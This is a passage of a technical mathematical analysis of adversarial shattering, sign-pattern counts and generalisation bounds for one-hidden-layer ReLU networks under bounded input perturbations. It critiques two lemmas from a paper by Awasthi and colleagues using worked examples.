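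Awasthi and colleagues remark that in standard settings the VC dimension, here d, would bound the number of sign patterns. Strictly, it bounds the number of neurons that the data can shatter, and Sauer's lemma then gives a bound on the number of patterns. In the plane, for example, d = 2, but without an adversary ten neurons can have 20 of the 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns, because ten lines through the origin cut the plane into 20 sectors.

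A perturbation budget breaks the symmetry. When ε = 0, the entry for example i and neuron j depends only on x_i and w_j. When ε > 0, it also depends on s_i and hence on every neuron, so adding a column can change the entries in existing columns. The standard results on dual shattering assume that existing entries stay the same when a column is added.

### A margin that depends on the whole network

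Neurons that are on must have w_j·x_i > −εw_j·s_i, and those that are off must have w_j·x_i < −εw_j·s_i. The unperturbed inputs therefore lie on either side of a threshold that is generally not zero. This reminded Awasthi and colleagues of fat shattering, a version of shattering for real-valued functions in which the values must lie above or below their thresholds by a margin.

The classical definition, which *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) traces to Kearns and Schapire (1994) and to Alon and colleagues, fixes a margin γ > 0. A class of functions γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_k if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_k such that, for every labelling of the points by 0 and 1, some function h in the class satisfies

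- h(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ wherever the label is 1,
- h(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ wherever the label is 0.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It can replace the VC dimension in generalisation bounds. For classifiers with margin ρ, for instance, *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) gives a bound that depends on the class only through its fat-shattering dimension at scale ρ/16.

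The thresholds may differ between points, but they and γ must stay the same for all labellings. An example from Kleer and Simon shows the effect of separate thresholds and a margin. Without a margin, the class of all non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] cannot shatter even two points if they share one threshold, because no such function is above the threshold at the left point and below it at the right one. If each point has its own threshold, the class shatters sets of any size, because the thresholds can increase from left to right and a function can pass slightly above or below each one. With a margin of γ, the class can shatter only about 1/(2γ) points, because the thresholds must be at least 2γ apart.

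In adversarial shattering, neurons take the place of points, but the threshold −εw_j·s_i depends on the example as well as the neuron. In the four-point sample with ε = 1, neuron 2's threshold is 0.707 at (3, 3), 0 at (3, −1) and 0.1 at (10, 0.1), where its input equals the threshold. Fat shattering would allow neuron 2 only one threshold for all these examples.

The gap between neurons that are on and off varies too. Suppose the weight vectors are orthonormal, all output weights are 1 and the label is +1, and consider an example that leaves k ≥ 1 neurons on and none at zero. The best step has length 1 and moves equally against the k neurons that are on, so it lowers each of their inputs by ε/√k and leaves the others unchanged. Each of the k unperturbed inputs must therefore exceed ε/√k, and the rest must be below zero. A neuron that is on by itself needs an input above ε, but 100 neurons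 that are on together each need only an input above 0.1ε. If the weight vectors are not orthogonal, the step also moves the inputs of neurons that are off, and the thresholds depend on all the angles between the weight vectors. A bound on the fat-shattering dimension at one fixed scale therefore doesn't automatically limit how many neurons a sample can adversarially shatter.

### Ties between best steps

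The definition assumes that only one step, s_i, minimises the margin. At (−1, −1) with ε = 1, every permitted step gives an output of 0, so they all minimise it. Most of these steps leave both neurons off, but the step (1, 0) puts neuron 1 exactly at zero, and (0, 1) does the same to neuron 2. The point therefore has three possible patterns. The total for the four-point sample is 4 whichever pattern is used, because none of the three occurs at another point.

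In other samples, the choice can change the total. For example, a three-dimensional input could have neuron inputs (−0.5, −0.5) and a third coordinate of 5. With ε = 1, the adversary can leave both neurons off or put either or both at zero, and the output is 0 in every case. Four copies of this example could therefore have one to four patterns, depending on which steps the definition selects.

In their proof of the formula for the best step, Awasthi and colleagues choose a step that puts every neuron at zero when P is empty. No such step exists for (−1, −1), because it would have to reach the origin, which is √2 away. The appendix in which Z must be empty needs the opposite choice, a step that leaves every neuron strictly off. A simpler convention would be to group all examples with an empty P together. Their worst-case margin is zero, so the exact step doesn't affect the loss.

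Steps with different sets P can also tie, as in the earlier example with u = (1, −1), but there the slightest change in neuron 2's input breaks the tie. A convention is still necessary because Π*_S and C*_S cover all weights, including those for which an example produces such a tie.

### Labels and output weights

The count Π_S(W) also depends on the output weights u and the labels y, although the notation shows only the weight vectors. This dependence arises because u and y help determine the adversary's step. Without an adversary, the count uses the sign of w_j·x_i, which doesn't depend on u or y. In the table, the four points, the two weight vectors and ε = 1 stay fixed, and only the output weights or the labels change.

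| Output weights u | All labels | Pattern of (10, 0.1) | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | P = {1}, Z = {2} | 4 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | P = {1, 2} | 3 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | P = {1, 2} | 3 |
| (1, 0.05) | +1 | P = {1, 2} | 3 |

With negative labels, the adversary tries to increase the output, so it raises the inputs of both neurons at (10, 0.1). With u = (1, −1), it lowers neuron 1's input and raises neuron 2's. With u = (1, 0.05), it still gains from lowering neuron 2's input, but so little that the best step reduces that input by only 0.05 and leaves the neuron on.

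The label and the output weights enter the adversary's problem only through the products y_i u_j, so reversing every label has the same effect as reversing the sign of u. This leaves Π*_S and C*_S unchanged because the class contains both versions of each network. Reversing only some labels has no such equivalent and may change both numbers. Awasthi and colleagues include u among the weights when they define the partitions, so Π*_S is the largest value of Π_S(W) over all W and u.

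### Shattering part of a network

Arguments in the style of Sauer's lemma depend on which subsets of the neurons a sample can shatter. In ordinary shattering, restricting the labellings to a subset is unambiguous, because the label of one object doesn't depend on which other objects are present. In adversarial shattering, there are two ways to restrict them. One can let the adversary attack the whole network and then look only at the neurons in the subset, or remove the other neurons first and let the adversary attack the neurons that remain.

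These give different answers even for a subset with one neuron, such as neuron 2 of the orthonormal network with u = (1, 1), positive labels and ε = 1.

| Point | Neuron 2 after an attack on the whole network | Neuron 2 after an attack on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | on | on |
| (3, 0.9) | on | not on |
| (3, −1) | off | off |

At (3, 0.9), an adversary attacking only neuron 2 can direct its whole budget at that neuron and reduce its output to zero. Against the whole network, the best step is diagonal, which lowers the total output to 2.49 and leaves neuron 2 on with an input of 0.19. Switching neuron 2 off would use so much of the budget that the total could fall only to 2.56.

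A sample shatters a single neuron if the neuron is on for some example and not on for another. The sample of (3, 0.9) and (3, −1) therefore shatters neuron 2 within the whole network but not when the neuron is taken on its own. The sample of (3, 2) and (3, 0.9) shatters neuron 2 on its own but not within the whole network, so neither form of shattering implies the other.

The definition covers only the full set of neurons, so it doesn't specify which form to use for a subset. Awasthi and colleagues use both. For their version of Sauer's lemma, they take the patterns of the whole network and delete neurons from them. For their limit on the number of neurons that a sample can shatter, they calculate the adversary's step from those neurons alone. Combining the two results requires showing that the forms agree for the networks in question, or proving the limit for subsets of a larger network.

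## How the perturbation budget changes which patterns can occur

A larger budget may leave fewer sign patterns, because a neuron that stays on under attack must have been on by some margin. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that, under certain assumptions, a sample can adversarially shatter only on the order of 1/ε² neurons. A network with n orthonormal weight vectors (so n ≤ d) and output weights of 1, attacked with a Euclidean budget, is simple enough to test the idea by hand. Let a_j = w_j·x be the input of neuron j before the attack. The example x then has norm at least √(Σ a_j²), with equality when x lies in the span of the weight vectors.

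### Positive labels

The adversary wants to make the sum of the outputs small. As already noted, an example that leaves k ≥ 1 neurons on and none at zero must have a_j > ε/√k on the active set P and a_j < 0 elsewhere. These conditions are also sufficient. When they hold, any step s of length at most 1 satisfies

Σ (a_j + εw_j·s)₊ ≥ Σ_P (a_j + εw_j·s) ≥ Σ_P a_j − ε√k.

The first inequality holds because dropping neurons from the sum, or replacing a positive part (z)₊ by z, never increases the total. The second follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, since the sum of k orthonormal vectors has length √k. The step s = −(1/√k) Σ_P w_j, which moves equally against the k vectors, attains the lower bound. It lowers each active input by ε/√k, which leaves it positive, and does not change the others. No other step gives equality in Cauchy–Schwarz, so P is exactly the set of neurons that are on after the attack.

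If the k active inputs are all just above ε/√k and the others are just below zero, the norm of the example is just above ε for any k. Any example with only negative inputs gives the empty subset. Positive examples with norms just above ε can therefore shatter any number of neurons up to d.

For four neurons and ε = 1, sixteen examples with norms of about 1.02 are enough. In the table, neurons outside P have an input of −0.01, except in the last row.

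| Neurons on | Number of subsets | Input of each active neuron | Threshold ε/√k | Active input after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.020 | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1 | none (all four inputs are −0.51) | – | – |

The same sixteen examples shatter the four neurons for every budget ε below 1.02. Raising the budget within this range shrinks the outputs but changes no pattern. At ε = 1.02, the adversary can switch off every neuron in every example, and all sixteen sets P become empty. More generally, positive examples of norm B can shatter n ≤ d neurons for any ε < B, but cannot shatter even one for ε ≥ B.

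So far no neuron has ended exactly at zero. Now suppose that some inputs are positive but small, and that the budget is too small to switch everything off. The adversary then lowers every positive input by the same amount c, or to zero if the input is smaller than c, where c is chosen so that the squares of the reductions add up to ε². The proof is nearly the same as before, but for a neuron that ends at zero, we replace (z)₊ by the smaller quantity (a_j/c)z instead of dropping it. We then apply Cauchy–Schwarz to the weighted sum.

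A neuron therefore ends up in Z whenever its input lies between 0 and c. Without an adversary, the input would have to be exactly zero, which does not happen for a typical example. The adversary therefore makes more patterns possible. With four neurons and ε = 0, a typical example has one of 2⁴ = 16 patterns. With ε > 0, all 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 triples (P, Z, N) with a non-empty P are possible. Counting all cases with an empty P as one pattern brings the total to 66. Norms just above ε are again enough for all of them.

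### Negative labels

With y = −1 the adversary tries to make the sum of the outputs large. A sum of positive parts equals the largest sum over any subset Q of the neurons, because the best subset keeps the positive terms and leaves out the negative ones. The adversary's problem is therefore to maximise

Σ_Q (a_j + εw_j·s)

over both Q and s. For a fixed Q, Cauchy–Schwarz gives the best step, which moves equally along the weight vectors in Q. The worst-case output is then

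max over Q of ( Σ_Q a_j + ε√|Q| ).

The set P is the subset that attains this maximum. Turning on one more neuron when k are already on changes the value by a_j + ε(√(k+1) − √k). A neuron thus stays off only if

a_j ≤ −ε(√(k+1) − √k).

This condition is also sufficient when the k active inputs are nonnegative, apart from ties at equality. The square root grows more and more slowly, so if adding one neuron does not help, adding several does not help either. No neuron ends at zero unless the worst-case output is zero, so the extra patterns found for positive labels do not occur here.

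The empty subset is now the expensive one. For k = 0 the condition is a_j ≤ −ε for every neuron, because the adversary could otherwise spend the whole budget on turning on a single neuron. Such an example has norm at least ε√n. If all the labels are negative and no example has norm above B, the sample can shatter n neurons only if

n ≤ (B/ε)².

The limit is exact. Every other subset is possible at a smaller norm, and raising the inputs of the active neurons increases the norm to B without changing the pattern. A sample with enough examples can therefore shatter n neurons whenever n ≤ d and n ≤ (B/ε)².

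Awasthi and colleagues had this 1/ε² behaviour in mind, but it rules out very few patterns. Suppose a network has 500 neurons, with B = 10 and ε = 1. Negative examples can then shatter at most 100 neurons. The empty subset cannot occur because it would need a norm of √500, about 22.4. A subset with one active neuron needs the other 499 inputs to be about −0.414 or lower, which takes a norm of 9.25, and larger subsets need a smaller norm still. Only one of the 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets is therefore impossible. The empty subset is also the only impossible one in any network with 101 to 583 neurons.

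If one of the 500 neurons is on in every example, the other 499 can form every combination of on and off. The examples then shatter those 499 neurons in the sense that applies when the adversary attacks the whole network, although the same examples could not shatter a network made up of those 499 neurons alone. No real sample has 2⁴⁹⁹ examples, so the practical consequence is that the budget allows every example in a sample to have a different pattern.

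### Comparison with fat shattering

The limit (B/ε)² has the same form as a classical bound on the fat-shattering dimension of linear functions x ↦ w·x. *Further Results on the Margin Distribution* (Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 1999) states that for weight vectors of norm at most 1 and points of norm at most B, the fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is at most (B/γ)². This bound does not depend on the dimension of the space, which may be infinite.

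MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension for linear classifiers* gives a short proof. It is shorter still with all thresholds at zero, which loses nothing here, because *Margin in Abstract Spaces* proves that non-zero thresholds never help a class that is convex and contains −f whenever it contains f. Suppose the linear functions γ-shatter the points x₁, …, x_n. For every choice of signs y_i there is then a w of norm at most 1 with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ γ for all i. Adding these n inequalities and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

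nγ ≤ w·(Σ y_i x_i) ≤ ‖Σ y_i x_i‖₂.

If the signs are random, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean of ‖Σ y_i x_i‖₂² is Σ‖x_i‖₂² ≤ nB². At least one choice of signs therefore makes ‖Σ y_i x_i‖₂ at most B√n. Hence nγ ≤ B√n, which is the bound.

Adversarial shattering requires exchanging the roles of weights and data, and the argument still holds. Orthonormal weight vectors attain the bound, since the example Σ y_j γw_j has norm γ√n and gives every neuron the desired input of γ or −γ.

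When γ = ε, the fat-shattering bound and the negative-label limit are identical, but the norms an example needs are not. The next table gives the smallest norm at which an example can produce a given subset of four neurons, with ε = γ = 1 and thresholds at zero for fat shattering. In some cases the norm must be slightly above the value shown.

| Neurons on | Fat shattering | Adversarial, negative label | Adversarial, positive label |
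|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Fat shattering requires every neuron to meet the full margin in every labelling, so every subset requires γ√n. An adversary instead has one perturbation budget for the whole network. With negative labels, only the empty subset requires as much as γ√n, and with positive labels, every subset requires less.

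One could still try to apply the classical bound to positive labels by looking for the margin that the patterns do guarantee. When no neuron is at zero, active inputs exceed ε/√k, which is at least ε/√n, and the others are below zero. A threshold of ε/(2√n) therefore separates them with margin γ = ε/(2√n). Putting this into the bound gives

n ≤ (2B√n/ε)² = 4n(B/ε)².

The number of neurons cancels, leaving ε ≤ 2B. This condition is weaker than the obvious requirement ε < B and does not limit n.

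The problem is the shrinking margin, not that thresholds may differ between examples. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) allows each linear function an arbitrary constant offset, which in the exchanged roles gives every example its own threshold, shared by all neurons. The resulting bound is only about 6.7 times (B/γ)². That constant factor would do no harm if the margin stayed near ε, but the margin can be as small as ε/(2√n) when n neurons are on.

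### Very small and very large budgets

Changing the budget moves the set P for a single example in opposite directions depending on the label. The table shows this for an example with neuron inputs (3, 2, 1) and a positive label, and for its mirror image with inputs (−3, −2, −1) and a negative label. Both input vectors have norm √14, about 3.74.

| Inputs (3, 2, 1), label +1 | P | Inputs (−3, −2, −1), label −1 | P |
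|---|---|---|---|
| ε below 1.73 | {1, 2, 3} | ε up to 1 | empty |
| 1.73 to 3 | {1, 2} | 1 to 4.83 | {3} |
| 3 to 3.74 | {1} | 4.83 to 9.44 | {2, 3} |
| 3.74 and above | empty | above 9.44 | {1, 2, 3} |

As ε tends to 0, every example whose inputs are all non-zero returns to the pattern it has without an adversary. The upper bound (B/ε)² on the number of neurons a sample can shatter then tends to infinity. Since a sample can never shatter more than d neurons, (B/ε)² is the tighter bound only when ε > B/√d. For images with 784 pixels and norm 10, that means a Euclidean budget above about 0.36.

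Awasthi and colleagues' bound assumes ‖x‖ ≥ ε, so it does not cover budgets larger than the norm of the data, but the intuition that larger budgets allow fewer patterns does hold there. Every positive example has an empty P, since the adversary can move it to the origin. Negative examples can still vary. With six neurons and a budget slightly above the norm, all 63 non-empty subsets can occur. Every neuron must be on in a negative example only when ε exceeds (√n + √(n−1))‖x‖, which is roughly 2√n times the norm, or about 45 times for 500 neurons. The whole sample then has at most two different sets P, one for each label.

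### Samples with both labels

One positive example can remove the restriction for negative labels. In the network with 500 neurons, B = 10 and ε = 1, the only missing subset was the empty one, and a positive example with all its inputs below zero supplies it. A sample with 2⁵⁰⁰ − 1 suitable negative examples and this positive one would shatter the network.

The restriction fails even for a sample with only negative labels if the output weights can change, because reversing the sign of u has the same effect as reversing every label. With u = (−1, …, −1), negative examples with norms just above ε can shatter any number of neurons up to d. A budget below the norm of the data can therefore prevent negative examples from shattering a particular network, but it places no limit of the form (B/ε)² on the number of neurons they can shatter in some network in the class.

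## Bounding the number of patterns

Awasthi and colleagues bound the number of sign patterns in two steps. They first limit the number of neurons that a sample can adversarially shatter, which they do for orthogonal weight vectors. A version of Sauer's lemma then converts a limit of t neurons into a bound on the number of patterns, and for n neurons this bound is at most (n + 1)^t. If t is at most a constant times 1/ε², it follows that

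Π*_S ≤ n^(O(1/ε²)).

Such a bound would be polynomial in the number of neurons and independent of the input dimension. Awasthi and colleagues state it "under certain assumptions" and leave the general case open. It relies on Lemmas 11 and 12, which are in an appendix. The calculations below test these lemmas on networks small or regular enough to work through by hand.

### From shattering to a count

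Lemma 11 is the counting step. Suppose that no example leaves a neuron exactly at zero, so that every pattern is a split of the neurons into on and off. Suppose also that the sample shatters no set of more than t neurons. Then

Π_S(W) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t).

The proof is by induction on n + t. With no neurons, the only pattern is the empty one, and with t = 0, no neuron changes state, so all examples share one pattern. In both cases the sum is 1.

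For the inductive step, let A be the set of patterns. When we delete neuron 1, any two patterns that differed only in that neuron become identical. Let A′ contain one pattern from each such pair and every pattern that had no partner. The patterns in A′ are distinct on the other n − 1 neurons and shatter no set of more than t of them, so by the induction hypothesis A′ has at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, t) members.

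The discarded patterns are the second members of the pairs. If they shattered t of the remaining neurons, A would shatter those t neurons together with neuron 1, because each discarded pattern occurs in A both with neuron 1 on and with it off. So the discarded patterns shatter at most t − 1 neurons, and there are at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, t−1) of them. Adding the two sums with Pascal's rule, C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), gives the result.

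A network with three orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of 1 illustrates the lemma. The sample has seven examples with negative labels and norms of about 1.2, and ε = 1.

| Neuron inputs before the attack | After the attack | Examples of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.85, −0.85), in any order | (1, −0.85, −0.85) | 3 |
| (0, 0, −1.2), in any order | (0.71, 0.71, −1.2) | 3 |
| (0.69, 0.69, 0.69) | (1.27, 1.27, 1.27) | 1 |

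Every non-empty set of neurons is P for one example, so there are seven patterns. The sample shatters each pair of neurons. Neurons 2 and 3, for instance, are both off in the example where only neuron 1 is on. The sample does not shatter all three neurons, because they are never all off. With t = 2, the lemma allows 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 patterns, which is the number that occur. Deleting neuron 1 leaves four patterns on neurons 2 and 3. Three of them occur with neuron 1 both on and off, which gives the 4 + 3 in the induction.

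The proof deletes neurons from existing patterns and does not involve the adversary, so it does not require working out what the adversary would do to a smaller network. Lemma 11 is the ordinary Sauer lemma for a table of on/off entries with a row for each example and a column for each neuron.

### Neurons at zero

Without the requirement that no neuron is ever at zero, the formula can fail. Take ten orthonormal neurons with output weights of 1, positive labels and ε = 1. Let neuron 1 have input 10 in every example, and let the other nine have inputs of 0.01 or −0.01 in all 512 combinations. The adversary uses almost all of its budget to lower neuron 1's input and the rest to push the small positive inputs to zero. The set P is {1} in every example, so no neuron is shattered and the formula with t = 0 allows only one pattern. But there are 512 different triples (P, Z, N), because each of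 the other nine neurons can be either at zero or off.

A fairly simple fix is to count the sets P and the sets P ∪ Z separately. These two sets determine the triple, so the number of triples is at most the number of different sets P multiplied by the number of different sets P ∪ Z. If neither collection shatters more than t neurons, the ordinary lemma applies to each, and Π_S(W) is at most the square of the sum above, which is still polynomial in n. This adds a second condition to verify, and it fails badly in the ten-neuron example, where the sets P ∪ Z shatter nine neurons.

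### The limit for orthogonal weight vectors

Lemma 12 is meant to supply the number t. It concerns t neurons with orthogonal weight vectors, output weights of 1 and an adversary with a Euclidean budget. Fix some p > 1 and let p* be its dual exponent. The lemma uses three further quantities:

- B is the largest p-norm of any example.
- w_min is a lower limit on the Euclidean norm of every weight vector.
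- τ is an upper limit on the size of the whole weight matrix. To compute that size, take the Euclidean norm of the t weights attached to each input coordinate, then the p*-norm of the resulting d numbers.

If the sample adversarially shatters the t neurons, then

t ≤ 4τ²c₂²B² / (ε²w_min²),

where c₂ = √2 · (Γ((p*+1)/2)/√π)^(1/p*) is a constant from Khintchine's inequality and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For p = 2 the constant is 1.

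The proof starts from the adversary's best step. For a non-empty subset P, let v be the sum of the weight vectors in P, and let Δ be v minus the sum of the remaining weight vectors. With a positive label and no neuron at zero, the best step is −v/‖v‖₂. An example x that produces P therefore satisfies

- w_j·x > ε(w_j·v)/‖v‖₂ for every neuron in P,
- w_j·x < ε(w_j·v)/‖v‖₂ for every other neuron.

Adding the inequalities for P and subtracting the others gives Δ·x > ε(Δ·v)/‖v‖₂. By Hölder's inequality, Δ·x is at most B‖Δ‖_p*. After multiplication by ‖v‖₂,

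B‖v‖₂‖Δ‖_p* > ε(Δ·v).

Shattering means that, for every non-empty P, some example satisfies this inequality. Both sides are zero when P is empty, so the inequality also holds on average over a random P that contains each neuron with probability 1/2.

On the right-hand side, the average of Δ·v is half the sum of the ‖w_j‖₂², because the cross terms cancel. On the left, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the average of the product by the root of the average of ‖v‖₂² times the root of the average of ‖Δ‖_p*². Since the weight vectors are orthogonal, the average of ‖v‖₂² is again half the sum of the ‖w_j‖₂². The vector Δ is a sum of the weight vectors with random signs, and Khintchine's inequality, in a version for vectors, bounds the average of ‖Δ‖_p*² by 2c₂²τ². Putting the pieces together and squaring yields

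Σ‖w_j‖₂² < 4c₂²τ²B²/ε².

The left-hand side is at least t·w_min², which completes the proof.

The lemma has to assume that Z is empty. Awasthi and colleagues infer this from orthogonality, but the earlier two-neuron example showed that it does not follow. The lemma also needs an assumption about the labels, because the proof uses the best step for a positive label. For a negative label the step is v/‖v‖₂, the summed inequality becomes Δ·x > −ε‖v‖₂, and averaging it gives no limit on t.

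Orthogonality is less essential to the averaging than it looks. Suppose Z is empty but the weight vectors are not orthogonal, and let q be ‖Σw_j‖₂² divided by Σ‖w_j‖₂². The average of ‖v‖₂² is then (1 + q)/4 times Σ‖w_j‖₂², and the same proof gives a limit of

2(1 + q)τ²c₂²B² / (ε²w_min²).

Orthogonal vectors have q = 1, which recovers the factor of 4. Vectors with random directions have q near 1 on average, and vectors that all point the same way have q = t. This extension matters for wide hidden layers because at most d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal.

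### A limit that contains the number of neurons

For p = 2, the condition on τ already limits t by itself. The size of the weight matrix is then the square root of Σ‖w_j‖₂², so

τ² ≥ Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≥ t·w_min², and hence t ≤ τ²/w_min².

This limit uses neither the data nor the adversary, and it is smaller than the lemma's limit whenever B > ε/2, which includes the whole range B ≥ ε that the generalisation bound covers. For example, if a network has 100 neurons with orthonormal weight vectors, B = 10 and ε = 1, the smallest permitted τ² is 100, and the lemma allows the sample to shatter up to 40,000 neurons.

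The apparent 1/ε² behaviour comes from holding τ fixed while t varies. Setting τ² to its smallest permitted value in the last inequality of the proof cancels the weights and leaves ε < 2B. The fat-shattering bound for positive labels reduced to nearly the same condition. Even a sharper proof could not bound t in terms of B/ε alone, because positive examples with norms just above ε can shatter any number of orthonormal neurons up to d.

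The lemma can give a nontrivial bound when p is below 2. Let p = 4/3, let each neuron read a single coordinate, with w_j the j-th unit vector, and let every example have 4/3-norm at most 3ε. Then τ² is √t and c₂² is √3, so the lemma gives √t ≤ 4√3 · 9, or t ≤ 3,888. The exact limit on the number of neurons the sample can shatter is 80. When all t neurons are on, each of the t coordinates must exceed ε/√t, so the example's 4/3-norm is larger than t^(1/4)·ε. Since that norm is at most 3ε, t must be below 3⁴ = 81.

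The lemma is loose by a factor of about 49 here, but it still rules something out, unlike when p = 2. When p < 2, an example with a small p-norm cannot have many moderately large coordinates, which it would need to keep many neurons on. Both limits grow like 1/ε⁴ in this network, rather than 1/ε², because τ increases with the number of neurons.

### Attacking a subset or the whole network

Even a correct and useful bound on t would not be enough, because Lemma 11 requires a bound for subsets of neurons within the whole network, and Lemma 12 gives one only for neurons attacked on their own.

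The sample of seven examples shows that the difference invalidates the bound. If only two of the three neurons are present, leaving both off requires inputs of −1 or less, and so a norm of at least √2, about 1.41. The examples have norms of about 1.2, so they shatter no two neurons taken alone. With t = 1, the counting formula allows at most 1 + 3 = 4 patterns, but the sample has seven.

The example (0, −0.85, −0.85) shows the problem. Against the whole network, the adversary does best by using its budget on neuron 1, and neurons 2 and 3 stay off. Without neuron 1, it would use the whole budget to raise the input of one of the others to 0.15.

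The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of neurons. Suppose a network has 20 neurons with orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of 1, and all examples have negative labels and norm 2ε. For each subset of k neurons, with k from 1 to 19, one example gives the neurons in the subset an input of 0 and each of the others an input of −2ε/√(20 − k). For the full set, the example gives every neuron an input of 2ε/√20.

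By the earlier calculation for negative labels, a neuron outside the subset stays off if its input is below −ε(√(k+1) − √k). The tightest case is k = 1, where the input of −0.459ε is still below the threshold of −0.414ε. The neurons in the subset start at zero and rise to ε/√k, so they are on. No neuron ends at zero. Every nonempty subset is therefore P for some example, so the sample has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 patterns.

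Five neurons considered alone can all stay off only if the example has norm at least √5·ε, about 2.24ε. The sample therefore shatters no five neurons considered alone, so t is at most 4. Within the whole network, however, the sample shatters any 19 neurons, because the remaining neuron can be on in every example used.

| Network | Patterns in the sample | t, subset attacked alone | Sum for this t | t, whole network attacked | Sum for this t |
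|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neurons, norms about 1.2ε | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 neurons, norms 2ε | 1,048,575 | 4 | 6,196 | 19 | 1,048,575 |

Lemma 11 is thus correct, and exact in both rows, if one attacks the whole network, but it is false if "shattered" means what it does in Lemma 12. For negative labels, Lemma 11 cannot be repaired by proving the limit of Lemma 12 for subsets of a larger network, because in the second row all but one of the neurons are still shattered when the budget is half the norm of the data.

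### A case where the argument works

The two notions can be reconciled when the data limit how many neurons are on at once. Suppose that the weight vectors are orthonormal, the output weights are 1, the labels are positive and no neuron ends at zero. Suppose also that the absolute inputs to the neurons, |w_j·x|, add up to at most M in every example. If k neurons are on after the attack, each of their inputs exceeds ε/√k, so together they exceed ε√k. Hence

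k < (M/ε)².

An example that turns on every neuron in a subset turns on at least that many neurons in the whole network, so the limit also applies to subsets. Lemma 11 then gives a bound of the promised form n^(O(1/ε²)). Directly counting the patterns with at most t neurons on gives the same sum of binomial coefficients without the lemma.

M can be too large for the condition to help. If an example of norm 10 spreads evenly over 500 neurons, the neurons' inputs add up to 10√500, about 224. With ε = 1, the limit on k is then 50,000, a hundred times the number of neurons. The condition helps only when each example strongly activates a few neurons and gives the rest inputs close to zero.

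*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024), which Awasthi co-wrote, uses a related condition without an adversary. It studies networks with s hidden neurons, of which at most k are active for any one input. A standard bound on the Rademacher complexity of one-hidden-layer networks grows in proportion to s. The sample size derived in the paper corresponds to growth like √(ksd), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the input dimension. This is an improvement when s exceeds about kd. Extending such a result to robust learning would require the neurons to be sparsely active at the perturbed inputs, which sparsity on the original data does not guarantee.

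### From one network to the whole class

The generalisation bound contains Π*_S, which is a maximum over the whole class. But the lemmas concern one weight matrix at a time, and Lemma 12 applies only to matrices with orthogonal columns and output weights of 1. The class also contains networks with nearly parallel weight vectors, networks with output weights of both signs, and networks with one weight vector far smaller than the rest, for which τ/w_min can be arbitrarily large.

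For Euclidean norms, the claimed bound on Π*_S is false without some further restriction. Let n ≤ d, and take the 2ⁿ positive examples with norms of about 1.02ε that shatter n orthonormal neurons. Once scaled to meet the norm limits, the network with these neurons belongs to the class, so Π*_S is at least 2ⁿ. The ratio of the data norm to the budget stays at about 1.02 as n grows, while 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The network satisfies every condition of Lemma 12 for a suitable τ, and no neuron ends at zero. The only change as n grows is that τ² must be at least n.

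One could restrict the class until a bound does hold, but the bound would be useful only if it were below the sample size m, which the number of patterns never exceeds. With 50,000 examples and t = 4, the counting formula exceeds m once there are 34 neurons, where it gives 52,956. For a hidden layer of 500 neurons, it gives 125,251 even with t = 2. A limit of the form t ≤ (B/ε)² would therefore be informative for such a layer only if it forced t down to 1, which requires a perturbation budget of more than about 70% of the norm of the largest example.

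### Later work on the growth function

No later paper appears to bound the ε-adversarial growth function or correct the two lemmas. The proceedings record of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues shows no correction. Frank's list, *Publications and Preprints*, mentions an extended version of a different paper with the same co-authors, but not of this one.

Frank later worked on different questions. The doctoral thesis *A Theory of Adversarial Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2024) examines which classifiers minimise the expected adversarial loss, when the best one is essentially unique, and when minimising a convenient substitute for the error rate also minimises the error rate under attack. These questions concern the true distribution of the data, not the gap between performance on a sample and on new data. The thesis has no chapter on sign patterns, and its bibliography omits the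 2020 paper. None of the papers up to 2025 in ML Anthology's *Frank, Natalie* returns to the subject either.

Before the two lemmas appeared, Qi and Wilder (2019) related the growth number of an entire network under attack to the growth numbers of its individual neurons. Despite the similar name, these growth numbers count how a class of functions can label inputs, not how inputs divide the neurons of one network.

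*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and a 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues use covering numbers instead to study the adversarial Rademacher complexity. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a class. The 2026 paper compares its result for deep networks with the bound that Awasthi and colleagues proved for one hidden layer.

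## From pattern counts to a generalisation bound

With a good bound on the number of sign patterns, Theorem 10 of Awasthi and colleagues would give a bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the network class. The theorem uses the two counts for the whole class: Π*_S, the largest number of groups into which any network divides the sample, and C*_S, the number of different partitions that the class produces.

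### The theorem

The class contains the ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ and ‖w_j‖_p ≤ W. The adversary's budget is measured in an r-norm with 1 < r < ∞, and every example has ‖x_i‖_r ≥ ε. Let p* be the dual exponent of p, let B be the largest p*-norm of any example, and let D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) as before. The theorem states that

ℜ_S(F̃) ≤ ( ΛWD(B + ε) / √m ) · C*_S · √Π*_S.

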